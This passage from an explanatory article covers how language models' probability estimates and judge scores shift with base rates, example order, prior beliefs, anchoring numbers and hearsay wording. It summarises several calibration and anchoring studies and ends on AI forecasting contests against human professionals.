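If the model's estimate is 60%, its odds are 1.5. The true starting odds are 1 to 9 and the assumed ones were 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are $1.5\times\tfrac19\approx0.17$, and the probability is about 14%. If the success rate is 10% in the office's whole archive rather than the 30% in the list, the same correction lowers the estimate for the experienced leader from 67% to 34%.

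*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) uses the formula for systems that must choose between a document in the prompt and what a model already knows. It notes that the correction is exact only if the probability was calibrated at the old base rate and only the base rate has changed. For the office, the second condition means that the successes in the prompt must be typical of successes in general, and the failures typical of failures. If somebody picked the five most celebrated successes, experienced leaders may be far more common among them than among successes in general, and adjusting the base rate does not correct this. On both of the paper's test collections, calibration error was lowest when the correction used the true base rate, but on one it was still high because more than the base rate had changed.

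The estimate needs correcting if the office chose its cases by their outcome. But if it chose the ten past projects most like the new one, whatever their results, their success rate is an estimate for projects of that kind, and adjusting it to the archive's 10% would be wrong.

### The mix and order of the labels

The correction also needs $\pi_0$, the base rate that the model has absorbed, which may differ from the share of successes in the prompt. According to the summary in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2021 that models favour not only labels that are frequent in the prompt, but also labels that appear near its end and words that were common in their training data.

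Zhao and colleagues' remedy, *contextual calibration*, measures the lean directly. The office would replace the description of the eleventh project with "N/A" and ask the model again. If the model still gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, it leans towards "yes" by odds of 7 to 3 before reading anything about the project. Dividing by these odds corrects a project's score of 0.8, or odds of 4, to odds of $4\div\tfrac73\approx1.7$, a probability of 63%. This assumes a blank project should get 50%. If only 10% of projects succeed, the formula above gives 16% instead.

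*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) questions whether "N/A" is neutral, since models rarely see such inputs in training. Its method has the model write a hundred new cases in the style of the examples, asks for the label of each, and averages the probabilities. The average is the base rate the model has taken from the prompt. The researchers tried this on GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019, with four labelled film reviews in the prompt. The implied share of positive reviews rose with the number of positive examples, but it exceeded one half for every mix except four negatives, so the model also had a bias towards positive labels.

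In the same experiment, the model ranked reviews very well whatever the mix and order of the examples, with an average AUROC typically above 0.95. Its positive-or-negative verdicts were much worse and varied with the prompt, with an average F1 score (a measure of verdict quality that also runs up to 1) that hardly reached 0.8. The examples mostly moved all the probabilities up or down together. Changing the base rate can correct this kind of error, and doing so improved the verdicts on 12 tasks and 12 models. But the researchers' estimates of the real base rate were too unstable to use, so the method assumes that each label is equally common. The office would therefore have to replace that assumption with its own base rate of 10%.

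Rearranging the same examples can take a model from near-random guessing to near the best known accuracy, as Xu, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions*. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders. Xu and colleagues sampled 24 orders and kept the four for which the model's average probability, over a set of unlabelled cases, was closest to the known base rate. This raised accuracy and reduced calibration error on the models of the time. The funding office could do the same with its pending applications, keeping an order for which the average probability of success is near 10%. Xu and colleagues also found that correcting with a blank input can cause overconfidence. If the model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.7 for a review and 0.3 for the blank input, the corrected probability for the review is 0.84.

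The order of the reference projects should not affect an ideal reasoner's estimate unless it carries information, such as a trend over time. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement. In their example, a drug company has results for the first 50 of 100 patients in a trial and has a model invent the rest, one after another. The invented results contain no new information, so on average the prediction for patient 100 should equal the prediction for patient 51. If the two differ on average, the model has changed its estimate by reading its own output.

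Falck and colleagues gave models 50 yes-or-no results with a known underlying rate and let them continue the list. Over 25 further results, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 results, more models left that range. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with a list of 80 invented patients, each with or without a symptom and a disease. These models are old, but the office could create a similar situation by asking about twenty pending projects in one conversation. The model's earlier answers would become part of the prompt for the later ones, and they might act like reference cases even though nobody knows how those projects will end.

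The order of the examples can affect the model's predictions even when the labels are balanced. Kossen and colleagues switched the meaning of the labels partway through the prompt, so that "positive" marked good reviews in the first half and bad ones in the second. The full prompt contained equally many examples of each rule, yet the model's predictions favoured the later one. If an office listed its projects from oldest to newest, the model would therefore tend to give the recent ones extra weight. That might suit the office if conditions have changed, but the recent projects would get the extra weight whether or not they had.

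### What the model believed beforehand

Reference cases have less effect when they contradict what the model learned in training. Kossen and colleagues reversed the labels in the prompt, so that every good review was "negative" and every bad one "positive". The models learned the reversed rule well enough to beat chance, but they stayed much less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the models about the reversal helped at first but did not close the gap. With meaningless labels such as A and B, the models learned equally easily whichever way the labels were assigned.

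Reversed labels are artificial, but the office could face a similar situation if its reference list contradicts common opinion, for example because its projects with experienced leaders fail more often. A model may then move its estimate only part of the way towards the office's own record. That would be reasonable with ten projects, which are weak evidence against general experience, but it would be an error with several hundred.

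Stating the base rate in words doesn't reliably produce the right shift either. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Raising the stated rate from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds for every text by 16, so a text rated 30% likely to be AI-written at the lower rate should be rated 87% likely at the higher one. Six models trained only to continue text shifted their estimates too little, while most of their assistant versions, which had further training, shifted them too much. An office that knows its base rate is safer adjusting the model's estimates itself.

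Models can also make counting errors before any belief affects the estimate. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave models observations of several variables and asked for frequencies and conditional frequencies, such as how often an outcome occurs when a given feature is present. Larger models did well when the prompt contained finished counts, but when it contained the raw list, performance fell sharply as the list grew, because the models miscounted how often each combination had occurred. Changing which label went with which count also changed the results, although the arithmetic was the same. None of the models tested was current, but the office can easily supply the counts itself, for example by writing that two of three successes and one of seven failures had experienced leaders.

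### Reference cases as a hidden test

More reference cases usually make a model's answers more accurate, but Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, found that they did much less to match the model's confidence to its accuracy. Calibration error changed erratically as cases were added and fell only slightly when averaged over tasks. On a task about when a model should call a software tool, calibration error rose while accuracy stayed stable. On a set of toxic and harmless comments, the error fluctuated even with the longest lists of cases.

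Choosing cases that resemble the target improves both performance and calibration. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* cites a 2022 finding by Liu and colleagues that similar examples improve performance. In Dhar and colleagues' tests, similar cases gave a lower average calibration error than random ones on all four models. Similar here means close in wording and topic, as measured by a separate model, so two projects about water pumps may count as similar even if they differ in the factors that decide whether they succeed.

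Dhar and colleagues' main contribution is CalibFormer, a small program that uses the reference cases to check the model. A language model reads its prompt in order, so before it reaches the fourth case's label, it has already computed a probability for that label from the first three cases and the fourth description. The prompt then gives the correct label. Ten reference cases therefore yield ten predictions with known results, which normally go unused.

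CalibFormer processes the labelled cases in order, followed by the target case. For each case, it receives the model's two highest label probabilities, along with whether the model's prediction on the previous case was right, the probability the model gave to that case's true label, and the squared error of that probability. At the target case, it estimates the probability that the model's answer is right, then adjusts the temperature of the model's distribution until the top answer has exactly that probability. If the model gave about 95% to its answers on the labelled cases but got a third of them wrong, CalibFormer will lower a 95% probability on the target case.

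Ten such predictions are too few to measure accuracy well, so CalibFormer learns beforehand how confidence usually relates to errors. Dhar and colleagues trained it once, on three open models and ten classification tasks, and tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. The table gives the average calibration error in percentage points. "Temperature" is the better of two simpler methods that fit a single temperature to the same reference cases.

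| Model | Reference cases | Uncorrected | Temperature | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Random | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Similar | 18.3 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Random | 20.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Similar | 18.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Random | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Similar | 8.3 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (four tasks) | Random | 12.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
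| Gemini 2.5 Flash (four tasks) | Similar | 10.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the hidden predictions at all. Fitting a single temperature removed more than half the error on Phi-4-mini and Gemma, and a plain logistic regression on summaries of the hidden predictions came within 0.4 points of CalibFormer's average. Two older methods did much worse on Phi-4-mini. Averaging the answers over five orders of the same random cases lowered the error only from 25.7 to 21.4, because averaging doesn't remove overconfidence that appears in every order. A correction that estimates the prompt's bias and removes it, similar in aim to contextual calibration, raised the error to 27.8.

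CalibFormer can also make a well-calibrated model slightly worse. On one set of product reviews, Qwen3.5-9B's error rose from 4.3 to 6.3 points. The method needs the model's token probabilities, or an estimate of them from repeated samples. Dhar and colleagues tested it on questions with settled answers, not on forecasts.

When the model makes a forecast, its training data may include the outcomes of the finished projects used as reference cases. It would then look more reliable on those cases than it can be on a project that hasn't started, and the correction would be too weak. Any bias in the selection of cases also biases the hidden test. If the office supplies five successes and five failures, the test measures how well the model does on an even mix, but few of the office's real projects succeed.

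### Updating when the ingredients are supplied

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability and a likelihood for each piece of evidence. A model could fail because it has the wrong values for these or because it combines them badly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) separates these two causes using ProteinWorld, an environment in which the model must work out which of eight fictional protein classes a sample belongs to. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and a full statistical description of how each class behaves in six possible experiments. After each result, the model states a new probability for every class. Since the prompt contains everything needed, there is a single right answer, which a program can compute.

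The second environment was a game of 20 Questions about animals. The game doesn't specify likelihoods, so Filbry and colleagues asked the model how probable each answer was for each animal. They then applied Bayes' rule to those numbers and compared the result with the probabilities the model gave after seeing all the answers together. This tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, but it can't detect a model that is consistently wrong about animals.

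In both environments, models without reasoning gave probabilities that were far from the correct ones after only a few pieces of evidence. The probability they gave to the true answer ended up more than 30 points below that of a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments or questions. Newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it a probability that was much too high or too low, while older models did no better than guessing.

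When models could reason before answering, the errors in the simple version of ProteinWorld nearly disappeared, and Gemma-4-31B matched the program throughout. The remaining errors were in arithmetic. In 20 Questions, reasoning helped all three models tested, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the exact likelihoods, so the sensible approach is to simulate them. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this approach without a hint. But it had no way to run a simulation, so it sometimes made up the output and continued from there, and its probabilities were badly wrong. Once Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation, and its error fell to nearly zero.

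These results show that current models can combine evidence correctly when they have time to reason and, where necessary, a computer. They are much weaker evidence that a model can answer the funding office's question, because nobody can tell the office how often successful projects have experienced leaders. The model must estimate that from ten cases or from general knowledge, and a bad estimate can make the answer wrong even if the arithmetic is perfect. The ten reference projects gave a likelihood ratio of 14/3. If experienced leaders actually run 50% of successful projects and 30% of failed ones, the ratio is only 5/3, and the same starting odds lead to a 42% probability of success instead of 67%. Writing out the calculation at least makes such an assumption visible, so that somebody who knows the field can dispute it.

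### Predicting a withheld result

Lorenz and Fritz tested the use of reference cases by withholding known results from three public benchmarks of hacking ability. Cybench reports one success rate for each of 20 AI agents, and CyberGym reports one for each of 23. BountyBench reports three rates for each of ten agents, for detecting, exploiting and patching security flaws. The prompt described the agents and gave every rate but one. Each estimate of the missing rate was the average of five answers from the same model, given in the roles of five different security experts.

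Estimates from the two frontier models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates across the benchmarks, and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the mean of the remaining cases would have produced average errors of 12.3 points on BountyBench, 20.0 on Cybench and 16.7 on CyberGym. Two open models did about as well as the frontier models. A third, Llama-4 Maverick, the only model without extended reasoning, had a correlation of just 0.74 on Cybench.

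The models' overall correlations on BountyBench, 0.95 and 0.97, overstate how well they estimate. Agents patched flaws far more often than they detected them, so giving the average for each type of task already produces a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the models' correlation was only 0.71. Reference cases also give little guidance about a target outside their range, and the largest error on CyberGym came where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent in the prompt.

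Lorenz and Fritz then removed information from the prompt to see what the estimates depended on. When they hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, leaving only the numbers, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. Restoring the benchmark description hardly helped, and most of the recovery came from restoring the agents' names. The model's written explanations also changed. In one answer without the names, it treated the numbers as a series and put the missing value where there seemed to be a gap, whereas with the names it compared the agent whose score was missing with stronger and weaker ones.

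The negative correlations might suggest that the models were reading the numbers backwards, but the design produces them by itself. Let $S$ be the sum of all $n$ success rates and $x_i$ the hidden one. The mean of the rest is

$$m_i=\frac{S-x_i}{n-1},$$

which falls as $x_i$ rises. Hiding a high value leaves a lower average behind. Claude Code, one of the agents on BountyBench, succeeded in 5% of detection tasks, 57.5% of exploitation tasks and 87.5% of patching tasks. The mean of the other two rates is 72.5% when detection is hidden, 46.25% when exploitation is hidden and 31.25% when patching is hidden, so the guess goes down each time the truth goes up. Someone who always guessed exactly the mean of the remaining agents on Cybench would get a correlation of −1.

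With 20 agents, these means differ only slightly, because each hidden value changes the average by a nineteenth of its size. A little random variation in the guesses is enough to weaken the correlation from −1 to something like −0.2 or −0.4. The models' results with hidden names are therefore what we would expect from noisy guesses near the average. In this design a judge with no useful information scores below zero, so a correlation of zero would be slightly better than uninformed guessing. The average error is easier to interpret, because the mean of the remaining cases is a fair baseline.

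Memory of the benchmark results alone doesn't explain the models' accuracy, even though the agents' names mattered. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench rates without showing any other results, the errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 when the models saw the other agents' results. For agents whose results appeared after the models' training data ended, the errors were 5.3 and 6.7 points, only slightly larger than for the full set. The models seem to have combined a general idea of which agents are strong with the numbers in the prompt, which showed how strength translates into scores on that test.

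The funding office can't count on the same help, because a model that has read a great deal about well-known AI agents has probably read nothing about a small team applying for its first grant. Unless the descriptions contain the facts that decide success, the office's situation is similar to the condition with hidden names, in which the model learns little more from ten labelled results than their average. The office can test this on finished projects by hiding one result at a time and having the model estimate it, first with full project descriptions and then with only the other results. If the error is the same both times, the descriptions aren't improving the estimate.

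## How numbers and wording in the prompt pull the estimate

A judge that knows nothing else about a project can sensibly start from the average of the reference results. But people also start from numbers that have nothing to do with the question. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the number they have just seen and don't move far enough away from it, which they called *anchoring*. A judge is anchored when a number in the prompt moves its estimate more than the information in that number justifies.

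### Evidence or anchor

Suppose the funding office's judge gives the eleventh project a 50% chance. The office then adds that an outside expert put the chance at 70%, and the judge's answer rises to 62%. The rise may be justified. Someone who trusted the expert as much as their own judgment would move to 60%, and further if they trusted the expert more. Reference results and market prices can justify a change in the same way. The office would have to know how good the expert is before calling any of the rise anchoring.

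Past project files can't show whether an expert's estimate in the prompt changes the judge's estimate. Experts tend to give strong projects high estimates, and so does a judge that ignores the experts, so their estimates would be correlated anyway. If a coin toss instead decides whether the prompt contains 10% or 90%, the projects that get 90% are no better on average than the others, and any consistent difference in the judge's answers must come from the number.

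Even then, the judge may be responding sensibly to what it reads. If the prompt presents a random 90% as an expert's opinion, a higher estimate is reasonable. To isolate anchoring, the prompt also has to make clear that the number is irrelevant, as the wheel did.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models 50 factual questions with numerical answers after showing them a figure that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. Some prompts said the figure came from an unrelated random-number generator, and others said the same figure came from a reliable reference source. Movement towards the generator's figure is anchoring, and any extra movement when the figure is credited to the reliable source is a response to that source.

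Many prompts don't make clear whether a number is a fact to accept or a claim to check. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, told six models that a short text had "exactly" a certain number of language errors and asked them to find the errors. When the stated number rose by four, the counts from four GPT and Claude models rose by 3.3 to 3.7, while those from two Gemini models barely changed. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when given no number. When told there were six, it listed that error and five false ones. Yang notes that the models may have been following the instruction, since the prompt presented the number as a fact, but even then their counts could not be used to check the number.

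### The anchoring index

The usual measure divides the change in the estimate by the change in the anchor:

$$\text{anchoring index}=\frac{\text{estimate after high anchor}-\text{estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor}-\text{low anchor}}$$

If anchors of 10% and 90% yield estimates of 30% and 46%, the index is $16/80=0.2$. An index of 0 means the two estimates were the same, and 1 means they differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel experiment, the index is $20/55\approx0.36$.

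Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the typical human anchoring index at 0.4 to 0.6. They measured the index in eleven models on 60 questions, such as how many fjords Norway has. Each model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure, then gave its own estimate. The average index ranged from 0.28 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for a very small Llama model. These averages probably overstate anchoring, because Huang and colleagues ignored the sign of each question's index and so counted random variation in the answers as anchoring too. A model could also reasonably take "higher or lower than 2,500?" as a hint that the answer is near 2,500.

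An obviously irrelevant number had less effect on the better models. When the prompt mentioned a slot machine that stopped on some number, GPT-4o's answers changed substantially on 13% of questions, compared with 37% after the higher-or-lower question, though Huang and colleagues used a different criterion for each. An earlier paper, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024), found that answers moved in the same direction as the hints in 151 of 162 comparisons, and that stronger models were consistently affected.

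Newer models vary widely. Jhang's experiment calculated the index on logarithms because the quantities differed so much in size. Qwen3-8B almost copied the figures from the random-number generator, with an index of about 0.95. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A low index may only mean that the model had already learned the answer, and a preliminary check suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol often had. Nobody knows yet whether the funding office's project will succeed, so a figure in that prompt might shift the same model's estimate more.

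### Earlier scores shown to a judge

The prompt given to a model judge often includes an earlier judge's decision. For example, a company may have one model score a draft, send the draft back for revision, and leave the old score in the prompt when a model scores the new version. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how the old score affects the new one.

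The experiment used 20 texts of fair to good quality, five each from summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Another added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. The texts never changed, so the earlier score contained no information about them. The researchers ran each combination of model, text and prompt 100 times at each of four sampling temperatures. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score.

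The table compares the full version with the plain prompt.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
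| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though for two of them the change was tiny. The change didn't consistently rise or fall with model size, since the smallest Llama's scores changed most and the middle one's least. The average change was only −0.05 for code review, compared with about −0.3 for the other three kinds of text. Texts that started between 3 and 4.5 also lost 0.23 points on average, so the drop can't be explained entirely by scores near 5 having more room to fall than to rise.

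If the earlier score acts as an anchor, a 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this with GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing. The text's mean score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. The probability that the score began with a 5 fell from 0.93 to practically zero, and the probability of a 4 rose from 0.07 to practically one. The resulting probabilities were almost identical whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The model seems to become stricter when told that a text has failed before, rather than being pulled towards the earlier score.

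The evidence for that reading is weak. The check covered only the first digit, so it would have missed a move from 4.2 to 4.5. On a summary that the same researchers used to test remedies, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, which is ordinary anchoring. The model can apparently respond either way, depending on the text.

The experiment can't show whether a high earlier score would raise the new one, because every earlier score was below the pass mark. The full prompt also added an attempt number and a new layout, so the earlier score may not account for the entire change. Nobody told the judges that the earlier scores were random, and a real low score would be some reason to mark the text down.

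Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested real decisions, using 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older model had got about half of them right. GPT-4.1 judged the messages again, with and without a wrong label presented as the earlier verdict. For the 222 messages that the older model had got wrong, this label was the older model's actual verdict. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it wasn't shown the label and 11.3% when it was.

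For the 219 messages that the older model had labeled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and showed it to GPT-4.1. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% without the label to 68.5% with it. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without the label, 17 (10.18%) flipped to the wrong label shown. These figures cover only wrong labels. In practice some earlier labels are right and would sometimes help, but neither part of the experiment measured this.

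### Where the pull arises inside the model

Huang and colleagues traced how anchors influence Llama-3.1-8B's answers to ten questions. They ran the model on a prompt, ran it again with part of the input corrupted, and then restored the original activations at one place at a time. If restoring a place brought back the original answer, that place had carried the influence. The words of the anchor mattered only in the first half of the model's layers. They concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it arises while the model is still combining words into basic meanings.

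If so, discounting the early layers' predictions should weaken the anchor. Huang and colleagues tried a method that contrasts an earlier layer's predictions with the final layer's. Depending on which layers they used, the share of questions with clear anchoring rose from 35% to 38% or 39% in Llama, and in a Qwen model it stayed at 40% or fell to 38%. These results don't support the idea, but they don't refute it, since the method wasn't designed for anchoring.

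A larger study found that the location depends on the model. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, gave four models 100 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence about a slot machine that included a number. The control prompts were identical except that a string of X's replaced the number. The connections carrying the number's influence were mostly in the early layers of two Llama models but in the middle and late layers of two Qwen models. Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of the most influential connections, which suggests that a model processes both similarly. Further training to follow instructions changed which connections mattered most, so a fix designed for one version of a model may not work on the next.

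*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) calculated the probability that six small, old models gave to every answer from 0% to 100% on questions like the one in the wheel experiment. High anchors usually shifted probability towards larger answers. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical shift was 7 points, compared with 20 in the original experiment, although the questions were different. The study also removed parts of the prompt in every combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to the probabilities. In one model, the high anchor raised the estimates even though its measured contribution was often smaller than the low anchor's. Such contribution scores are therefore a poor guide to how far a number pulls the answer.

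### Fact or hearsay

Wording can change an estimate even when the prompt contains no numbers. The office might write "the pilot worked" or "someone said that the pilot worked". Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured the effect of this kind of difference using short scenes, each paired with a statement that might be true of it. The task involves reasoning such as inferring rain from a wet street full of umbrellas, then doubting it after learning of a water-splashing festival nearby. Each model gave a probability for the statement before and after reading one new sentence, which began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Human annotators had already marked whether the new sentence should raise or lower the probability.

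Across 15 model setups, a sentence presented as something learned moved the probability in the marked direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Presenting the same sentence as hearsay reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 setups. For gpt-oss-120b, the reduction was too small to establish, and for Qwen3.5-4B, the probability moved slightly more with hearsay.

Some discount for hearsay is sensible, because people can be wrong or lie. The right size is unknown here, since the annotators marked only the direction in which an estimate should move, and Jhang doesn't claim that the models discount too much or too little. But the models also moved in the wrong direction more often after hearsay, which a simple discount doesn't explain, because it would shrink the movement without reversing it. The share of such reversals rose from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for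 the small model OLMo-2.

The discount was also uneven. For GPT-6.1 Sol, hearsay wording cut the average movement from 24.7 to 16.5 points when a sentence should lower the probability, but only from 25.9 to 23.3 when it should raise it. OLMo-2 showed the opposite pattern, ignoring most of the favourable hearsay and none of the unfavourable. Jhang noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. If it holds, an office that puts "the applicant reports that" before every fact could raise one model's estimates and lower another's. The office should at least word its evidence the same way for every project.

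### Remedies in the prompt

Two obvious remedies are telling the judge to work step by step and warning it to disregard earlier scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried both with GPT-4.1, on one summary and on the compliance messages that the older model had got right.

| Prompt | Change in the summary's score | Accuracy without a label | Accuracy with a wrong label | Correct judgments flipped to that label |
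|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.43 | 76.3% | 68.5% | 10.2% |
| Step by step | −0.63 | 68.0% | 62.6% | 13.4% |
| Warning | −0.46 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 4.3% |

The warning worked on the messages. It lowered accuracy by about two points when there was no label, but a wrong label then caused no net loss of accuracy. The warning failed on the summary, where the presence of an earlier score still lowered the new one by as much as before. Because the new score no longer depended on whether the earlier score was high or low, the anchoring index fell to about zero, and a comparison of only high and low anchors would have suggested that the warning had solved the problem.

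Step-by-step reasoning increased the shift on the summary, and it lowered accuracy on these messages even without a label. But it helped on the messages that the older model had got wrong. When shown the wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected 22.5% of them with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 11.3% with the plain prompt. With the warning, it also corrected 22.5%.

More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce anchoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on management decisions and found anchoring in all of them. On average, the anchor moved the answer by 16% of the length of the scale. Models with a separate reasoning phase were allowed up to 8,192 tokens for it, but Claude Haiku 4.5 used only about 600 on average and GPT-5.1 fewer than 120. Longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring within the range the models used, but the study can't rule out a benefit from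 much longer reasoning.

In one clear counterexample, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate prices with a seller that used anchoring as a tactic (*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*). Two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, resisted better when the prompt told them about the tactic, and QwQ resisted better even when it didn't. Reasoning may have helped here because a buyer has an obvious reason to distrust a seller's opening price, while a judge has less reason to distrust a figure in its own instructions.

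Several other remedies help one model and hurt another:

- Kraishan asked models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five test items, but only from about 16% of the scale to 15%, and with so few items the fall could be chance ($p=0.057$).
- Huang and colleagues had models set a standard for themselves before answering. The share of anchored questions fell from 35% to 25% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at about 40% in Qwen2.5-7B. Supplying background knowledge raised Llama's share to 51%.
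- Jhang asked for five weighted estimates and took their average. The index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. In the hearsay experiments, the same format also weakened the response to real evidence, cutting OLMo-2's average movement from 20.0 points to 6.3.

The only certain way to remove a number's pull is to leave it out of the prompt. Yang recommends this for error counts, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend it for earlier scores wherever the workflow allows. But when the number is useful, leaving it out deprives the judge of real information. The office can instead ask the judge for an estimate without showing it the expert's figure, then combine the two itself, with a weight based on the expert's record.

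### A test with random labels

The office needs its reference labels, but it can measure how they pull the judge's estimates. It takes twenty target projects and the usual ten reference projects, and has a computer randomly assign success or failure to the reference projects. Two of the ten succeed in one version and eight in the other. The office runs both versions twice, first presenting the labels as real results and then telling the judge they were assigned at random. It also runs a prompt with no labels, to detect a shift like the one in GPT-4.1's scores, which appeared whatever the number was.

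The average estimates might look like this (the figures are invented):

| What the office tells the judge | Two successes | Eight successes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results are real | 31% | 64% | 33/60 = 0.55 |
| A computer assigned them at random | 41% | 50% | 9/60 = 0.15 |

The 0.15 is anchoring, because these labels mean nothing and the judge has been told so. The 0.55 is mostly a response to apparent evidence, and the test can't show whether that response is the right size. For comparison, someone who knew only the ten results and started by treating every success rate as equally likely would move from 25% to 75%, an index of 0.83. A judge with detailed project descriptions should usually move less.

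Some of the movement will be due to chance, so the office should also run the same prompt twice. If a project's estimate typically differs by 10 points between two runs, the average difference over twenty projects has a standard error of about $10/\sqrt{20}\approx2.2$ points. An average movement of 9 points would then be too large to be plausibly due to chance, but one of 3 points could be.

Shuffling the real results tests whether the judge uses the project descriptions or only counts successes. The office keeps the number of successes the same but reassigns them to different projects, so that most now belong to teams with inexperienced leaders. A judge that only counts successes will give the same estimates as before. One that uses the descriptions should lower its estimates for experienced leaders and raise them for inexperienced ones, at least a little.

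## Accuracy and calibration on future events

Experiments with random and shuffled labels can show what moves a judge's estimate, but checking whether the estimate was good requires waiting for the outcome. Forecasting is the cleanest test because nobody knows the outcome when the model states its probability, so the model can't have learned it in training, and somebody else later settles the question by rules fixed in advance. A funding office that records a probability for every new project and waits for the results is running a slow version of the same test.

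Most forecasting contests measure accuracy with a Brier or logarithmic score, which combines calibration and discrimination. A model that ties with good human forecasters is therefore not necessarily well calibrated.

### Models against people

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval for automated forecasters, or bots. A bot may be one model with a prompt, or several models with search tools and code around them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of ten professional forecasters. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance ($p=0.935$). For a yes/no question, the score is

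$$100\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to whatever happened. If the professionals gave it 60%, a score of −0.26 means that the bots gave it 59.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots' average was −20.03, which would have put them at 49%.

Despite the tie, the true gap could be as large as 6 points in either direction, because a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points. The bots tied as a selected group with combined forecasts. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, and people held the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually.

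In the spring round, Metaculus chose the ten bots on the team by their scores on questions the professionals didn't answer, so that a bot couldn't be selected because of a lucky run on the shared questions. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

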